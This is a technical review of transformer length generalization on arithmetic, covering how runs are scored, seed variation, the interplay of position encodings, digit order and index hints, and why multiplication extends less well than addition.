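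The formula assumes that errors in different digits are independent, but often they aren't, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. When a model lines up the operands wrongly, it gets many digits wrong at once, and Bie and colleagues found that most of GPT-5's addition errors were misalignments. A model that misaligned 10% of its 100-digit sums, got nine-tenths of the digits wrong in those, and made no other mistakes would have a per-digit accuracy of 91%. The formula would predict an exact match rate of 0.008%, but the true rate would be 90%. Average per-digit accuracy therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many whole answers are right.

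### Scoring the worst token in each answer

Zhao and colleagues answered the objection with a score with no cutoff between right and wrong. They gave the model the correct answer up to each token and recorded the probability p it assigned to the correct next token. The loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero if the model is certain of the correct token and grows as p falls. They took the largest loss in each answer and averaged these maxima over the test set. If p on a difficult digit rises from 49% to 51%, exact match may change from wrong to right, but the loss hardly changes.

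They used the loss on the worst token because errors are rare and an average over all tokens would hide them. Suppose a model gives the correct digit a probability of 99% in 39 places and 30% in one. The model may well get the answer wrong, and its largest loss is 1.2, but its average loss is only 0.04.

The runs still formed clusters under this score and under a second version that used the lowest probability in each answer, most clearly for addition. The evidence was weaker for counting. The two-layer models showed the clearest split there, with about 25% of runs failing, but the failed runs' losses formed a broad bump instead of a narrow peak.

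This makes it less likely that the split comes from exact match, but a continuous score can also produce a split. For example, q^n is continuous in q but still pushes evenly spread runs toward the two ends. Taking the worst of 40 tokens also magnifies rare errors. A range of scores with no runs would be stronger evidence, because smoothly stretching or compressing the scale cannot fill such a gap. The loss results are smoothed histograms, and the amount of smoothing can affect how many peaks appear.

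### Hartigan's dip test

A formal test can help decide whether two peaks are more than an accident of sampling. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, start from the cumulative curve, which gives the share of runs at or below each score. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. With two clusters, it climbs, levels off in the gap and climbs again, which no single-peaked distribution can reproduce. The test finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve is closest to that of the data, and the dip is the largest vertical distance between the two curves.

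If half the runs score exactly 0% and the other half exactly 100%, the dip is 0.25. If only 10% score 0% and the rest 100%, it is 0.05, so a small group of failures is harder to detect. The test compares the observed dip with the dips that arise by chance in same-sized samples from a uniform distribution, in which every score is equally likely. In large samples, the uniform distribution is the single-peaked distribution hardest to tell apart from one with several peaks.

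According to R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, a significant dip test result means the distribution probably has at least two peaks. It doesn't establish that there are exactly two, or that the models in one of them have learned the task properly.

Zhao and colleagues reported dip tests for their language-model and grammar experiments, but not for addition or counting. They made 80 copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, each with a new random last layer, and retrained them on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies never learned the answer format and scored near 0%, while others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The loss was also split (dip test, p < 0.001). In the grammar task, small models turned statements into questions. The training questions fitted two rules, one of which gives nearly 100% accuracy on the test sentences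 and the other nearly 0%.

### Some failing runs may only be slow

Whether a run counts as a failure can depend on when training stops. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten seeds learned it at each of the two largest sizes. Successful runs learned it at very different points in training, and larger models tended to learn it earlier.

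Within a run, the probability of the correct token rose abruptly, just as several attention heads learned which positions to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the change into the checkpoint before it, which alone recovered most of the improvement. Long addition also relies heavily on finding the right earlier digits, so a similar process might separate successful addition runs from failed ones. However, these experiments tested whether a model had learned a skill at all, not whether it could apply one to longer inputs.

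Zhao and colleagues trained their models for at most 30,000 steps, or about a thirteenth as many tokens as Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) used for their main models. With longer training, some failing runs might have succeeded. Some successful runs might also have deteriorated, because accuracy on long sums can fluctuate a lot during training.

### A test only five digits past training

The 40-digit addition test is only five digits longer than the training length, an extension ratio of 1.14. The counting test requires more extrapolation, to twice the training length, but counting is an easier task than addition. All the models used RoPE, and the largest had about 40 million weights. The results don't establish how runs would divide with other position encodings, with much larger models, or on 100-digit sums.

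Testing at a single length can also create a split. Suppose every run adds perfectly up to some limit and fails completely beyond it, and the limits are spread evenly from 36 to 45 digits. A test at 40 digits would give 40% of the runs a score of zero and the rest a perfect score, so the scores would form two separate clusters even though the limits do not. Changing the scoring method, for example from exact match to loss, would not remove the split, but testing every run at many lengths would reveal the even spread of limits.

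In 2016, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever measured the longest carry chain that each of their Neural GPUs could handle, rather than the longest numbers. These limits formed two groups, with very few models in between.

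## Why do position encodings, digit order and index hints combine unpredictably?

The best addition result in Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) came from combining FIRE, randomized positions, reversed format and index hints. It's hard to say how much each one contributed, because its effect often depends on what it is combined with. Randomized positions, for example, greatly improved FIRE on long sums but made KerpleLog much worse.

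This is an interaction, like the possible one between initial weights and data order. Here is an example with invented accuracies on long sums:

| Invented accuracies | Standard format | Reversed format | Gain from reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without index hints | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| With index hints | 19% | 90% | 71 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains, 71 − 4 = 67 points. If it were zero, the effects of the two tricks would add up. Someone who tested reversal only without hints would see the 4-point gain in this table and conclude that reversal hardly matters.

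### What each trick did under each encoding

Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) compared RoPE, KerpleLog, NoPE and FIRE on sums in reversed format with index hints, then changed one part of the recipe at a time. With a training length of 40, the best of ten FIRE runs was nearly perfect up to 100 digits. The best runs with the other encodings declined visibly beyond 60 digits, and *Position as Probability* (2025) reports their accuracy at 100 digits as 0%.

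Removing the index hints hurt performance the most. Without them, no encoding could add numbers longer than those in training, even in its best run. RoPE and KerpleLog still had moderate accuracy within the training range, but NoPE and FIRE did badly with every seed, even on 40-digit sums. FIRE was the best of the four encodings with hints but one of the two worst without them. The effect also depended on training length, since NoPE and FIRE did reasonably well without hints when the training sums had at most 10 digits.

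Standard format was worse than reversed format under all four encodings. FIRE lost less accuracy than the others and roughly matched RoPE in reversed format, but it declined beyond 60 digits. Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) suggest that the longer sums required too much carrying. That is probably not the main reason, because they tested on random sums, where long carry chains are rare at any length. A carry passes through three or more columns in about 2% of random 40-digit sums and 4% of random 100-digit sums, so a model that got all of these wrong would lose only about four percentage points at 100 digits.

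The other two tricks both make it harder for a model to rely on exact positions. Randomized positions change the position numbers, while random spaces are filler tokens inserted into the sum. One might expect an encoding that benefits from one to benefit from the other, but the opposite happened:

| Trick added | FIRE | KerpleLog |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized positions | Much better | Much worse |
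| Random spaces | Much worse | Slightly better |

Random spaces also helped RoPE slightly and did serious harm to NoPE.

Because of these results, Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) chose the settings for both tricks separately for each encoding. This gives every encoding a fair chance, but the main comparison is then between combinations of encoding and settings, and FIRE's lead may come partly from randomized positions. The attention pattern also matters. In preliminary tests, models with index hints consistently failed on longer sums if question tokens could attend to later question tokens as well as earlier ones.

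### Is no position encoding the best choice?

Kazemnejad and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2023. They compared five options on ten tasks, including addition, copying and sorting, and ranked them by accuracy on inputs longer than those in training. NoPE had the best average rank. T5's relative bias came close. It adds a learned number to the attention score for each distance, with one shared number for all large distances. ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance, was in the middle, and RoPE and absolute encoding did poorly. Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) present FIRE's success as evidence against this ranking, but the two experiments had little in common:

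| | Kazemnejad and colleagues | Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten, including addition | Addition |
| Digit order | Standard | Reversed |
| Index hints | No | Yes |
| Training length for addition | 20 digits | 40 digits |
| Training examples | 100,000 per task | 30 million |
| Learned weights | 107 million | 25 million |
| Encodings | Absolute, T5, ALiBi, RoPE, NoPE | RoPE, KerpleLog, NoPE, FIRE |
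| Runs per setting | 3 | 10 |
| Main summary | Average rank | Best run |

The results don't directly contradict each other. Kazemnejad and colleagues never tested FIRE, which came out a few months later, and their ranking averages ten tasks, only one of which is addition. Average rank and best run also measure different things. An encoding that does fairly well on every run can have the best average rank, even if its best run is worse than that of an encoding that usually fails but occasionally succeeds.

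Index hints are probably the most important difference. Without them, FIRE failed on 40-digit sums, so adding it to the 2023 comparison might not have changed the winner. NoPE beat RoPE, the only other encoding in both studies, in the 2023 ranking, but RoPE did better on 40-digit sums in reversed format without hints. That second result is in-distribution, however, so it is weak evidence about longer inputs.

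The range of positions used in training also matters. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained absolute encoding only on the first part of the position range, so longer test inputs used untrained position vectors. Absolute encoding did better than NoPE when training included all positions. Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) also trained all positions, and their learned absolute encoding beat RoPE on addition with hints. They call this consistent with Kazemnejad and colleagues' ranking, but that ranking used fixed position vectors for absolute encoding and placed RoPE slightly ahead of it.

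Randomizing positions can also remove NoPE's advantage. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) followed the 2023 setup but drew positions at random, as decimal numbers instead of whole ones. Over three seeds, the resulting models did at least as well as NoPE.

Without such additions, NoPE still does well at copying. Nevermann and Gros found it more accurate than RoPE and ALiBi at distances outside the training range. They also trained models on two copying tasks with different ranges of distances. When the ranges were next to each other, the second task mostly hurt RoPE, but it mostly helped NoPE and ALiBi at distances not too far outside the training range. So an encoding can interact with the mix of training tasks as well as with the layout.

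### Forward and reversed sums with long carries

The benefit of reversing the digits depends on which sums are in the training and test data. Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) trained models with index hints and tested them on 50-digit sums, with 20 runs per setting. They compared answers in standard order, which they call forward addition, with reversed answers, keeping the operands in standard order in both cases.

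The easy test used random operands. The hard test used only sums with the longest possible carry chain for their length, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. Forward and reversed models both generalized well on the easy test. On the hard test, forward models did not generalize at all, while most reversed runs were perfect once the training length was above 40.

The difference makes sense because long carry chains are rare in random sums. A forward model that looks only a few columns ahead will get nearly all its training sums right, but it will fail when the carry starts 50 columns away. A reversed model avoids this problem because it never has to look ahead.

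Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) then changed the training data. For each sum, they first picked the length of the carry chain, with every length from zero to the full length of the number equally likely, and then drew digits to fit. Forward models trained on these sums also generalized to the hard 50-digit sums. The new data made a large difference to forward addition, but reversed addition already did well on the hard sums, so digit order also interacts with training data. The result shows that a transformer can learn to handle long carries in standard order, though reversed addition was quicker to learn.

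The results on the easy test may be consistent with the finding of Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) that standard format generalizes poorly even with hints. If the training length is 40, a 50-digit test is only 1.25 times as long as the sums in training. FIRE in standard format also did well at 50 digits and declined only beyond 60.

### When one subtask holds back the other

Many of these interactions follow from addition's two subtasks, finding the right digits and adding them. Suppose a model finds all the right digits in a share f of sums and gets all the carries right in a share c. If the two are independent,

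accuracy = f × c

The invented accuracies at the start of this section come from this formula. Hints raise f from 5% to 95%, and reversal raises c from 20% to 95%:

| | c = 20% (standard) | c = 95% (reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| f = 5% (no hints) | 1% | 5% |
| f = 95% (hints) | 19% | 90% |

Reversal multiplies accuracy by 4.75 in both rows, so reversal and hints do not interact when the effect is measured as a ratio. Reversal seems useless without hints only because it raises accuracy from 1% to just 4.75%. A large interaction in percentage points may therefore only mean that a correct answer requires two things to go right.

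The formula can't explain why randomized positions help one encoding and hurt another. Improving one subtask without affecting the other can't lower accuracy, so randomized positions must also do some harm. Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) believe that they keep a model from overfitting to the positions and distances in its training data. FIRE's small neural network could overfit in this way. KerpleLog has only two adjustable numbers, so it would benefit less but still lose the exact spacing of the digits. This explanation would fit the results, but it is a guess that the experiments did not test.

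Good evidence supports the carry half of the explanation. Forward models failed when carry chains were long and succeeded when they were short, as we would expect if reversal helps by making each carry a local calculation.

The evidence that hints help models find digits is less direct. When Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) gave 11-digit sums to models trained on up to 10 digits, the models often summed digits next to the correct ones. They then put the two digits of each column side by side, so that the model no longer had to match them up, but this did not help with longer sums. The models now made the same kind of mistake in the answer, placing digits one position away from where they belonged. Apparently the models had trouble keeping track of which column they had reached, information that index hints provide. Other schemes, such as abacus embeddings and *Position Coupling*, build digit alignment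 into the position encoding.

Testing whether reversal is useless without hints requires all four combinations of the two tricks, but both studies report only three. Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) left out standard format without hints, and Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) left out reversed answers without hints. The missing result in the 2024 study can't change the conclusion for long sums. Reversed format without hints had near-zero accuracy there, and standard format can't score below zero, so reversal can't have produced a meaningful gain without hints, though it did with them. The two tricks therefore interact when gains are measured in percentage points, but accuracy so close to zero can't show whether reversal improved the carries without improving the answers.

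Two other findings suggest that the explanation is incomplete. With encodings other than FIRE, models often failed to identify where the sum began or ended and stopped writing too early. Knowing when to stop is arguably a third subtask. *Shattered Compositionality* also reports that, on sums of four numbers below 1,000, models learned the digits with the highest place value first, whether or not the answers were reversed. Reversing the operands as well made no difference. If models learned reversed addition column by column, we would expect them to master the units first. The digit order that makes addition easier on paper therefore doesn't necessarily determine how training proceeds, although these sums were short and a model may still end up with a column-by-column method after learning the digits in another order.

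### Newer experiments that vary several factors at once

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, provide a complete two-by-two comparison on a different task. Five people each hold a colored ball, pairs of them swap, and the model has to state who ends up with which color. The training examples had 2 to 10 swaps. Each swap was either a single token or a short sentence of several tokens, and the model had either no position encoding or an absolute one. The model applied the same layer repeatedly, once for each swap in the example. These are the average exact-match accuracies over three seeds:

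| Form of each swap | Position encoding | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tokens | None | 0% | 0% |
| Several tokens | Absolute | 100% | 0.3% |
| One token | None | 100% | 90.6% |
| One token | Absolute | 100% | 18.0% |

With several tokens per swap, the model needed the position encoding to learn the task. With one token per swap, it learned the task without the encoding, and adding it cut accuracy on longer examples by 72.6 points. The difference of differences for 11 to 19 swaps is −72.9 points. Plausibly, the model needs positions to work out which words belong to the same swap, but no longer needs them for this when each swap is a single token, and relying on them then hurts accuracy on longer inputs.

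In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) combined nine position encodings with three model sizes and tried each combination on many tasks. They trained five seeds of each combination on inputs of up to size 32 and tested them up to size 256. No encoding worked for every task. Absolute sinusoidal encodings, which use fixed vectors, generalized when the model had to look up an item by its position in a list, while relative encodings worked when it had to find what had followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol. None of the 27 combinations passed the test for binary addition.

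Only one of the 135 models trained on a bracket-matching task with no limit on nesting succeeded, and it used NoPE. Different seeds might have produced no success, or a success with another encoding.

None of these experiments tests every combination of encoding, digit order and index hints on decimal addition. Doing this for the four encodings in Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024), with each of the four other tricks switched on or off, would take 56 recipes rather than 64, because NoPE has no positions to randomize. At ten runs per recipe, that is 560 models.

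### How many of these interactions could be seed noise?

Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) trained five or ten models per recipe and mostly compared the best ones. This can create interactions where none exist. Suppose that a run either succeeds or fails on long sums, and that all four recipes in a two-by-two comparison have the same success rate. The two tricks then have no effect. But by luck, three of the recipes might produce at least one success while the fourth produces none, and a graph of the best runs would show a large interaction. The chance of a false interaction of this or a similar kind is:

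| True success rate of every recipe | Best of 5 runs | Best of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 60% |
| 30% | 44% | 11% |
| 50% | 12% | 0.4% |

So the problem is serious only when success is rare. Success rates with different encodings at 100 digits are not known precisely enough to say which row applies.

Averages avoid this problem but still need many runs. Zhu and Chiang trained 20 seeds per setting on their lookup task, and one setting had an average accuracy of 84.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78.1% to 90.6%. With five seeds, the interval would be about twice as wide, roughly 12 points either way. A difference of differences combines four averages, which doubles the uncertainty again, to about 25 points either way.

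Long addition is probably worse, because its results are more spread out. If half the runs scored near zero and half near 98%, a difference of differences based on ten runs per recipe would be uncertain by about 60 points either way, so only very large interactions would be detectable.

Some of the reported effects are too consistent to be explained by variation between seeds. All ten FIRE runs with hints were perfect within the training range, and all the runs without hints did badly at 40 digits. If hints made no difference, randomly dividing 20 such runs into two groups of ten would separate the good from the bad this cleanly only about once in 90,000 tries. Seed variation also doesn't explain the failure of forward addition on hard carries, since none of the 20 runs at any training length generalized.

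Randomized positions had opposite effects on FIRE and KerpleLog, and these effects were large enough that they are probably real, but they are worth testing again with more seeds. The slight gains from random spaces with RoPE and KerpleLog could easily be noise. FIRE's lead at 100 digits is also less certain than the graph of best runs suggests, because one lucky run with another encoding would have closed the gap.

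## Why is multiplication harder to extend than addition?

With suitable layouts and position encodings, transformers can add numbers several times longer than those in their training data, at least on good runs. They have done much worse at multiplication. A column in an addition always contains two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, however long the numbers are. In a long multiplication, the middle columns contain more digit products as the factors get longer, and the carries grow too.

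### A product worked column by column

Take 57 × 68 = 3876. The school method multiplies each digit of one factor by each digit of the other. If we number the places from zero (units 0, tens 1, and so on), each digit product belongs in the column whose number is the sum of the two places:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
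| 1 | 5 × 8 + 7 × 6 = 82 | 5 | 87 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 × 6 = 30 | 8 | 38 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | none | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the general rule. If a(i) and b(j) are the digits of the two factors in places i and j, then

total(k) = sum of a(i) × b(j) over all pairs with i + j = k, plus carry(k − 1)

In long multiplication, with places numbered from zero at the right, the total for place k is the sum of the products of all digit pairs whose places sum to k, plus the carry from the previous place. The last digit of this total is digit k of the answer, and the rest is carried to the next place. Digit k therefore depends directly on every pair whose places sum to k, and through the carry on every pair whose places sum to less.

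When both factors have n digits, the middle column contains n digit products. The carry is largest when every digit is a nine, and it then reaches 9n − 1:

| Digits per factor | Digit products in all | Products in the middle column | Largest carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 35 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 89 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 40 | 359 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 899 |

Both subtasks of addition, finding the digits for each column and combining them, are harder in multiplication because longer factors contribute more digits to a column. Longer products therefore involve new combinations of digits and carry, while longer sums do not. When two random 10-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle column totals about 220 on average. For 20-digit numbers the average is about 450, which is more than nearly any column total in the 10-digit case. A model trained on 10-digit factors would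 have to handle totals it had rarely seen in training.

If only one factor grows, however, the column sums stay bounded. When a number of any length is multiplied by a two-digit number, no column has more than two products or a carry above 17. In principle, short examples can therefore cover every case, as they do in addition.

### Writing the answer directly or in steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and attention heads to produce each token. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² digit products, but if the model writes the answer directly, the whole problem takes only about 4n tokens (2n for the factors and up to 2n for the answer). That is about n/4 products per token, or one for 4-digit factors and ten for 40-digit factors. If each head can fetch only one pair of digits at a time, long enough factors need more heads than the model has. This count is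 rough, and a model might use a more efficient method, so the count doesn't establish what a fixed-depth model can compute.

If the model writes the units digit first, it can work out each carry from the products and written digits in the last few columns. Suppose it has written 6 and 7 in the example and now needs the carry into column 2. The products in column 1 sum to 82, but the digit written there is 7, so the incoming carry must have ended in 5. That carry was exactly 5, because it came from a single digit product, which carries at most 8. The total was therefore 87, and the carry into column 2 is 8. In general, looking back over two columns is enough to recover any carry below 100, which covers factors of up to 11 digits, and three columns are enough for up to 111 digits. The model still needs all the products in those columns, though, and their number grows with the length of the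 factors.

Written steps spread this work over more tokens. If the model first writes 57 × 8 = 456 and 57 × 6 = 342, each digit requires only one product of two digits and a small carry. The model can then shift the second result one place to the left and add the two. This makes the text much longer, with roughly n² digits for the first stage alone, and one mistake anywhere will usually make the final answer wrong.

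### Products no longer than those in training

By 2024, transformers could learn to write fairly long products directly. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used abacus embeddings, which give digits of equal place value the same learned position vector. On addition, five models trained on up to 20 digits were at least 95% accurate at 120 digits. On multiplication, models that applied a block of four layers four times were nearly perfect for factors of up to 15 digits, but the training data also went up to 15 digits, so this result is in-distribution.

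McLeish and colleagues gave each multiplication model eight times the computing budget of an addition model and needed more tuning to find settings that worked. When they used FIRE without abacus embeddings, high learning rates made training very unstable, and the models struggled with the longest products in the training range.

Ordinary training can also fail on much shorter products. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of four heads on 80,800 products of two 4-digit numbers, written in reversed format. It got about 1% of the answers right. Training longer or using a model with 12 layers and eight heads didn't improve accuracy.

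The same small architecture reached 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues trained it with written steps and gradually removed them. For 12 × 34, for example, the steps are 48, then 360, then the running sum 408. After each pass through the training data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The finished model solved all 1,000 test products without writing any steps. So two layers can represent a solution for 4-digit factors, and the difficulty is getting training to find it.

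The failed model got 81% of digits right. If its errors had been independent, about 18% of its eight-digit answers would have been fully correct, so the errors must have been concentrated in a few digits that were wrong almost every time. The training curves confirm this. The model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between. The column for one of those four contains four products of digits, but the column for another contains only one, so the number of products in a digit's own column can't fully explain the failure. The carries into these columns depend on the columns before them, which contain many products.

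### What the successful model did differently

Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor and measured how much each model's scores for each answer digit moved. In the successful model, the low digits of the factors influenced the middle digits of the answer, as multiplication requires. In the failed model, many of these long-range dependencies were missing. The researchers also trained a simple linear formula to read the column total, including the carry, from each model's internal vectors. The formula was far more accurate on the successful model.

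The successful model's attention patterns form a small tree, with digit pairs at the bottom and the answer digit at the top. In the first layer, each head attends to one pair of digits, and the model stores information about their product at the current token. It does this at many tokens, including those of the second factor, before it writes any of the answer. When it writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer look up the tokens where the relevant products are stored. For the hundreds digit, these products include a(2) × b(0), a(1) × b(1) and a(0) × b(2), as well as products from lower columns that affect the carry. The model also represents the ten digits on two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. The failed model had no visible pattern of this kind.

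If the missing column totals are the problem, teaching them directly should fix it. Bai and colleagues trained a linear formula on the output of each of two second-layer heads to predict the column total at every answer digit. They added the squared error of these predictions to the normal training loss as an auxiliary loss. With this change, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without written steps and learned a similar but not identical attention tree.

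This is good evidence that ordinary training got stuck because it never found the column totals. It doesn't show whether a model with the right attention tree could multiply longer numbers, because every problem multiplied two 4-digit numbers. The analysis also compares individual models, so it doesn't show how often each kind of training succeeds across seeds.

Large language models had trouble with the same task. Bai and colleagues cite results from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 and Llama-3.2 90B failed to multiply 4-digit numbers, while a model with 2 billion weights reached 95% after training on arithmetic. These models are now long out of date. Bai and colleagues also note that newer commercial models that multiply such numbers correctly may be using tools, in which case their scores are no evidence of what they can do unaided.

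### One longer factor

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared addition and multiplication under similar conditions. They trained models on numbers of up to 5 digits and averaged most results over three seeds. With a position encoding based on relative distance, one of their best addition models was 97% accurate on 15-digit sums and 21% on 20-digit sums. For multiplication, they kept the second factor at three digits or fewer and lengthened only the first. The models were nearly perfect when the first factor had 5 digits, but with a three-digit second factor they got nothing right at 6 digits. Even with a one-digit second factor, the best average accuracy was 12% at 6 digits and zero at 7.

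The type of model is probably part of the reason multiplication is harder to extend. Jelassi and colleagues used encoders, which predict all the answer digits at once, so the model can't recover a carry from digits it has already written. Nearly every column of a product passes on a carry, and carries were already the main difficulty in addition, where almost all the errors on 20-digit sums involved at least two carries in a row. Crowded middle columns can't explain the difficulty of multiplying by a one-digit number, because each column then has only one product and a carry of at most 8.

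Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When the task was to give only the last two digits of the product, which depend on only the last two digits of each factor, the best version was still 100% accurate at 35 digits. When the task was to give the last three, accuracy fell to 83% at 20 digits and 4% at 35. Models could process much longer inputs if the calculation stayed short.

To get full products right, Jelassi and colleagues added a few long examples to the training data, a method they call priming. Accuracy at 35 digits was close to 100% when the 5,000 training examples included 50 products of a 35-digit and a 3-digit number. Fewer than 25 long examples were not enough. Training on short products first and long ones afterwards required about 1,000 long examples, and the model then lost the ability to multiply the short ones.

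Priming can reach a chosen length with few long examples, but it isn't length generalization as defined here, because the training data now include 35-digit numbers. The models also succeeded only at the lengths in the priming set. After priming with even lengths alone, they could multiply numbers with an even number of digits but not those with an odd number, so they had evidently learned something specific to each length. Priming for every length from 6 to 35 digits took 500 long examples and gave over 95% accuracy throughout.

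Decoder-only models later extended one factor without such help. *Position Coupling* (2024) describes models trained to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by two-digit numbers. Like abacus embeddings, the method gives matching digits the same position number. The models wrote the answer directly, starting with the units digit. Models with one layer failed even on the training data, while those with two or more layers extended to longer factors. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) reports that such models can reach 100 digits or more.

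*Position Coupling* also proves that a transformer with two layers and ten heads in total can do this task up to a length that grows exponentially with the size of its internal vectors. Vectors of 100 numbers would be enough for a first factor of 2,045 digits. The proof gives weights that work but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. It agrees with the column analysis, in which the work per digit stays bounded when one factor stays short.

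### Two longer factors

No such bound applies when both factors grow. Cho and colleagues trained six-layer models on factors of 1 to 10 digits each and tested them on every combination of lengths up to 30. They compared NoPE, FIRE and position coupling, with and without written steps, and took the median of four seeds. Without written steps, none of the methods worked across the training range or beyond it.

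The written steps have two stages. For 37 × 925, the model first multiplies 37 by each digit of 925, starting with the units, and gets 185, 74 and 333. It then adds these products one at a time, shifting each one place further than the last, so the running total goes from 185 to 925 to 34,225. All of these numbers are written with their digits reversed and padded with zeros to the same length. Each token has three position numbers. One links the digits of 37 with the digits of the three products, another links each digit of 925 with its own product and running total, and the third lines up the columns for the additions.

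With intermediate steps written out, NoPE and FIRE had some success up to about 12 digits by 12. Position coupling did much better, with a median accuracy of at least 78.55% on numbers of up to 20 digits by 15. Multiplying numbers that long takes about 840 digits of working, so even 78.55% accuracy means the model gets about 99.97% of the digits right, if errors are independent. But the gain in length is modest, at 2 times for one number and 1.5 times for the other. The median is also taken over four runs, so the worst run could have failed completely without changing it.

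Cho and colleagues isolated the effect of a growing number of terms by training models to add between 2 and 10 numbers of up to 10 digits. Models that answered without writing intermediate steps could do this but had almost no success with more or longer numbers. Their attention maps explain this failure, since a model given 11 numbers attended to 11 places for every digit it wrote. With a written running total, it needed to attend to only two places, one in the next number and one in the latest total. The best of the models that used running totals had a median accuracy of at least 90% up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. This is probably the clearest evidence that the number of terms per column limits direct answers, since addition involves no digit products.

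Written steps help only if each step is small enough. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained six-layer models to write out every digit product with its zeros and then add them all at once. For 84 × 32, the last step is 2400 + 160 + 120 + 8 = 2688. Two three-digit factors can produce nine terms. The models usually got the separate products right and then failed at the sum. After 100,000 training steps, they solved all the test additions and subtractions but only 2 of the 25 multiplications (8%). They also solved no problems with 4-digit numbers, which were longer than any in training. These are single runs with small tests, so the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast with the one-at-a-time additions of Cho and colleagues suggests that smaller steps help.

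### Is the difficulty in multiplication or in the layout?

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) rejects Bai and colleagues' diagnosis, arguing that the long-range dependencies come from writing the problem as a single line of text. On a two-dimensional grid, every step of the school multiplication method involves only neighboring cells.

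Wei's experiment used binary numbers. The cell in row i and column j of the grid starts with the product of digit i of one factor and digit j of the other. At each step, the values move diagonally toward the first column, where they add up and pass their carries to the next row. A network with 321 weights learned this update rule from grids of 2-bit to 6-bit factors, then applied it over and over until nothing changed. It made no errors in tests on factors of up to 4,096 bits, an extension ratio of 683. Wei also trained ten seeds at each of four sizes:

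| Learned weights | Seeds that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 81 | 3 of 10 |
| 161 | 9 of 10 |
| 321 | 10 of 10 |
| 641 | 10 of 10 |

The smallest network depends heavily on the seed, as small addition models do. Slightly larger ones look reliable, but ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

The dependencies change with the layout, as Wei says, but this does not show that multiplication was never hard. The grid already contains every digit product when the network starts, in a position that reflects its place value, so only the adding and carrying remain. The training data also give the correct next grid for each step. The number of steps grows with the length of the factors, which a transformer that writes the answer directly can't match. Three transformers trained on the same grids, two with position encodings and one without, learned the single step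 perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids, so a good layout was not sufficient for them.

### Learning from every step of the calculation

The small network that Papazov and colleagues trained in 2025 to add by moving around a grid could also multiply. It learned from 750 examples in binary and 10,000 in decimal, with factors of up to 5 digits. The best models made no errors up to 600 binary or 180 decimal digits, where the computer's memory ran out. The test at each length used only ten random pairs and every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit.

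A network trained on input-output pairs is given only the answer, which has at most ten digits for two 5-digit factors. The record of a correct program for the same problem can run to 464 steps, each listing the symbol under the agent, the symbol the agent writes and the direction it moves. The network doesn't have to learn which digits belong together, because the record shows where to go next. It also doesn't have to combine many products at once, because the program handles one symbol at a time. The record omits the program's internal state, so the network still has to learn what to remember between steps.

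Papazov and colleagues support this choice with Gold's 1967 theorem that no learning method can identify every computable function from input-output pairs alone, even with unlimited examples. Identifying them all becomes possible with records of the steps. The theorem is about all computable functions together, so it doesn't rule out learning multiplication from pairs. The Neural GPU did learn binary multiplication that way, though it needed about 200,000 examples and its success varied with the seed.

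A year later, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) extended the results to 1,000 digits in both binary and decimal, again after training on at most 5, an extension ratio of 200. Multiplying two all-nines 1,000-digit numbers takes about 15 million steps, and the successful decimal models got every step right. Success still depended on how the learning rate changed during training, and longer training did not always help. A version of the network that works with probabilities could not fit even small sets of decimal examples.

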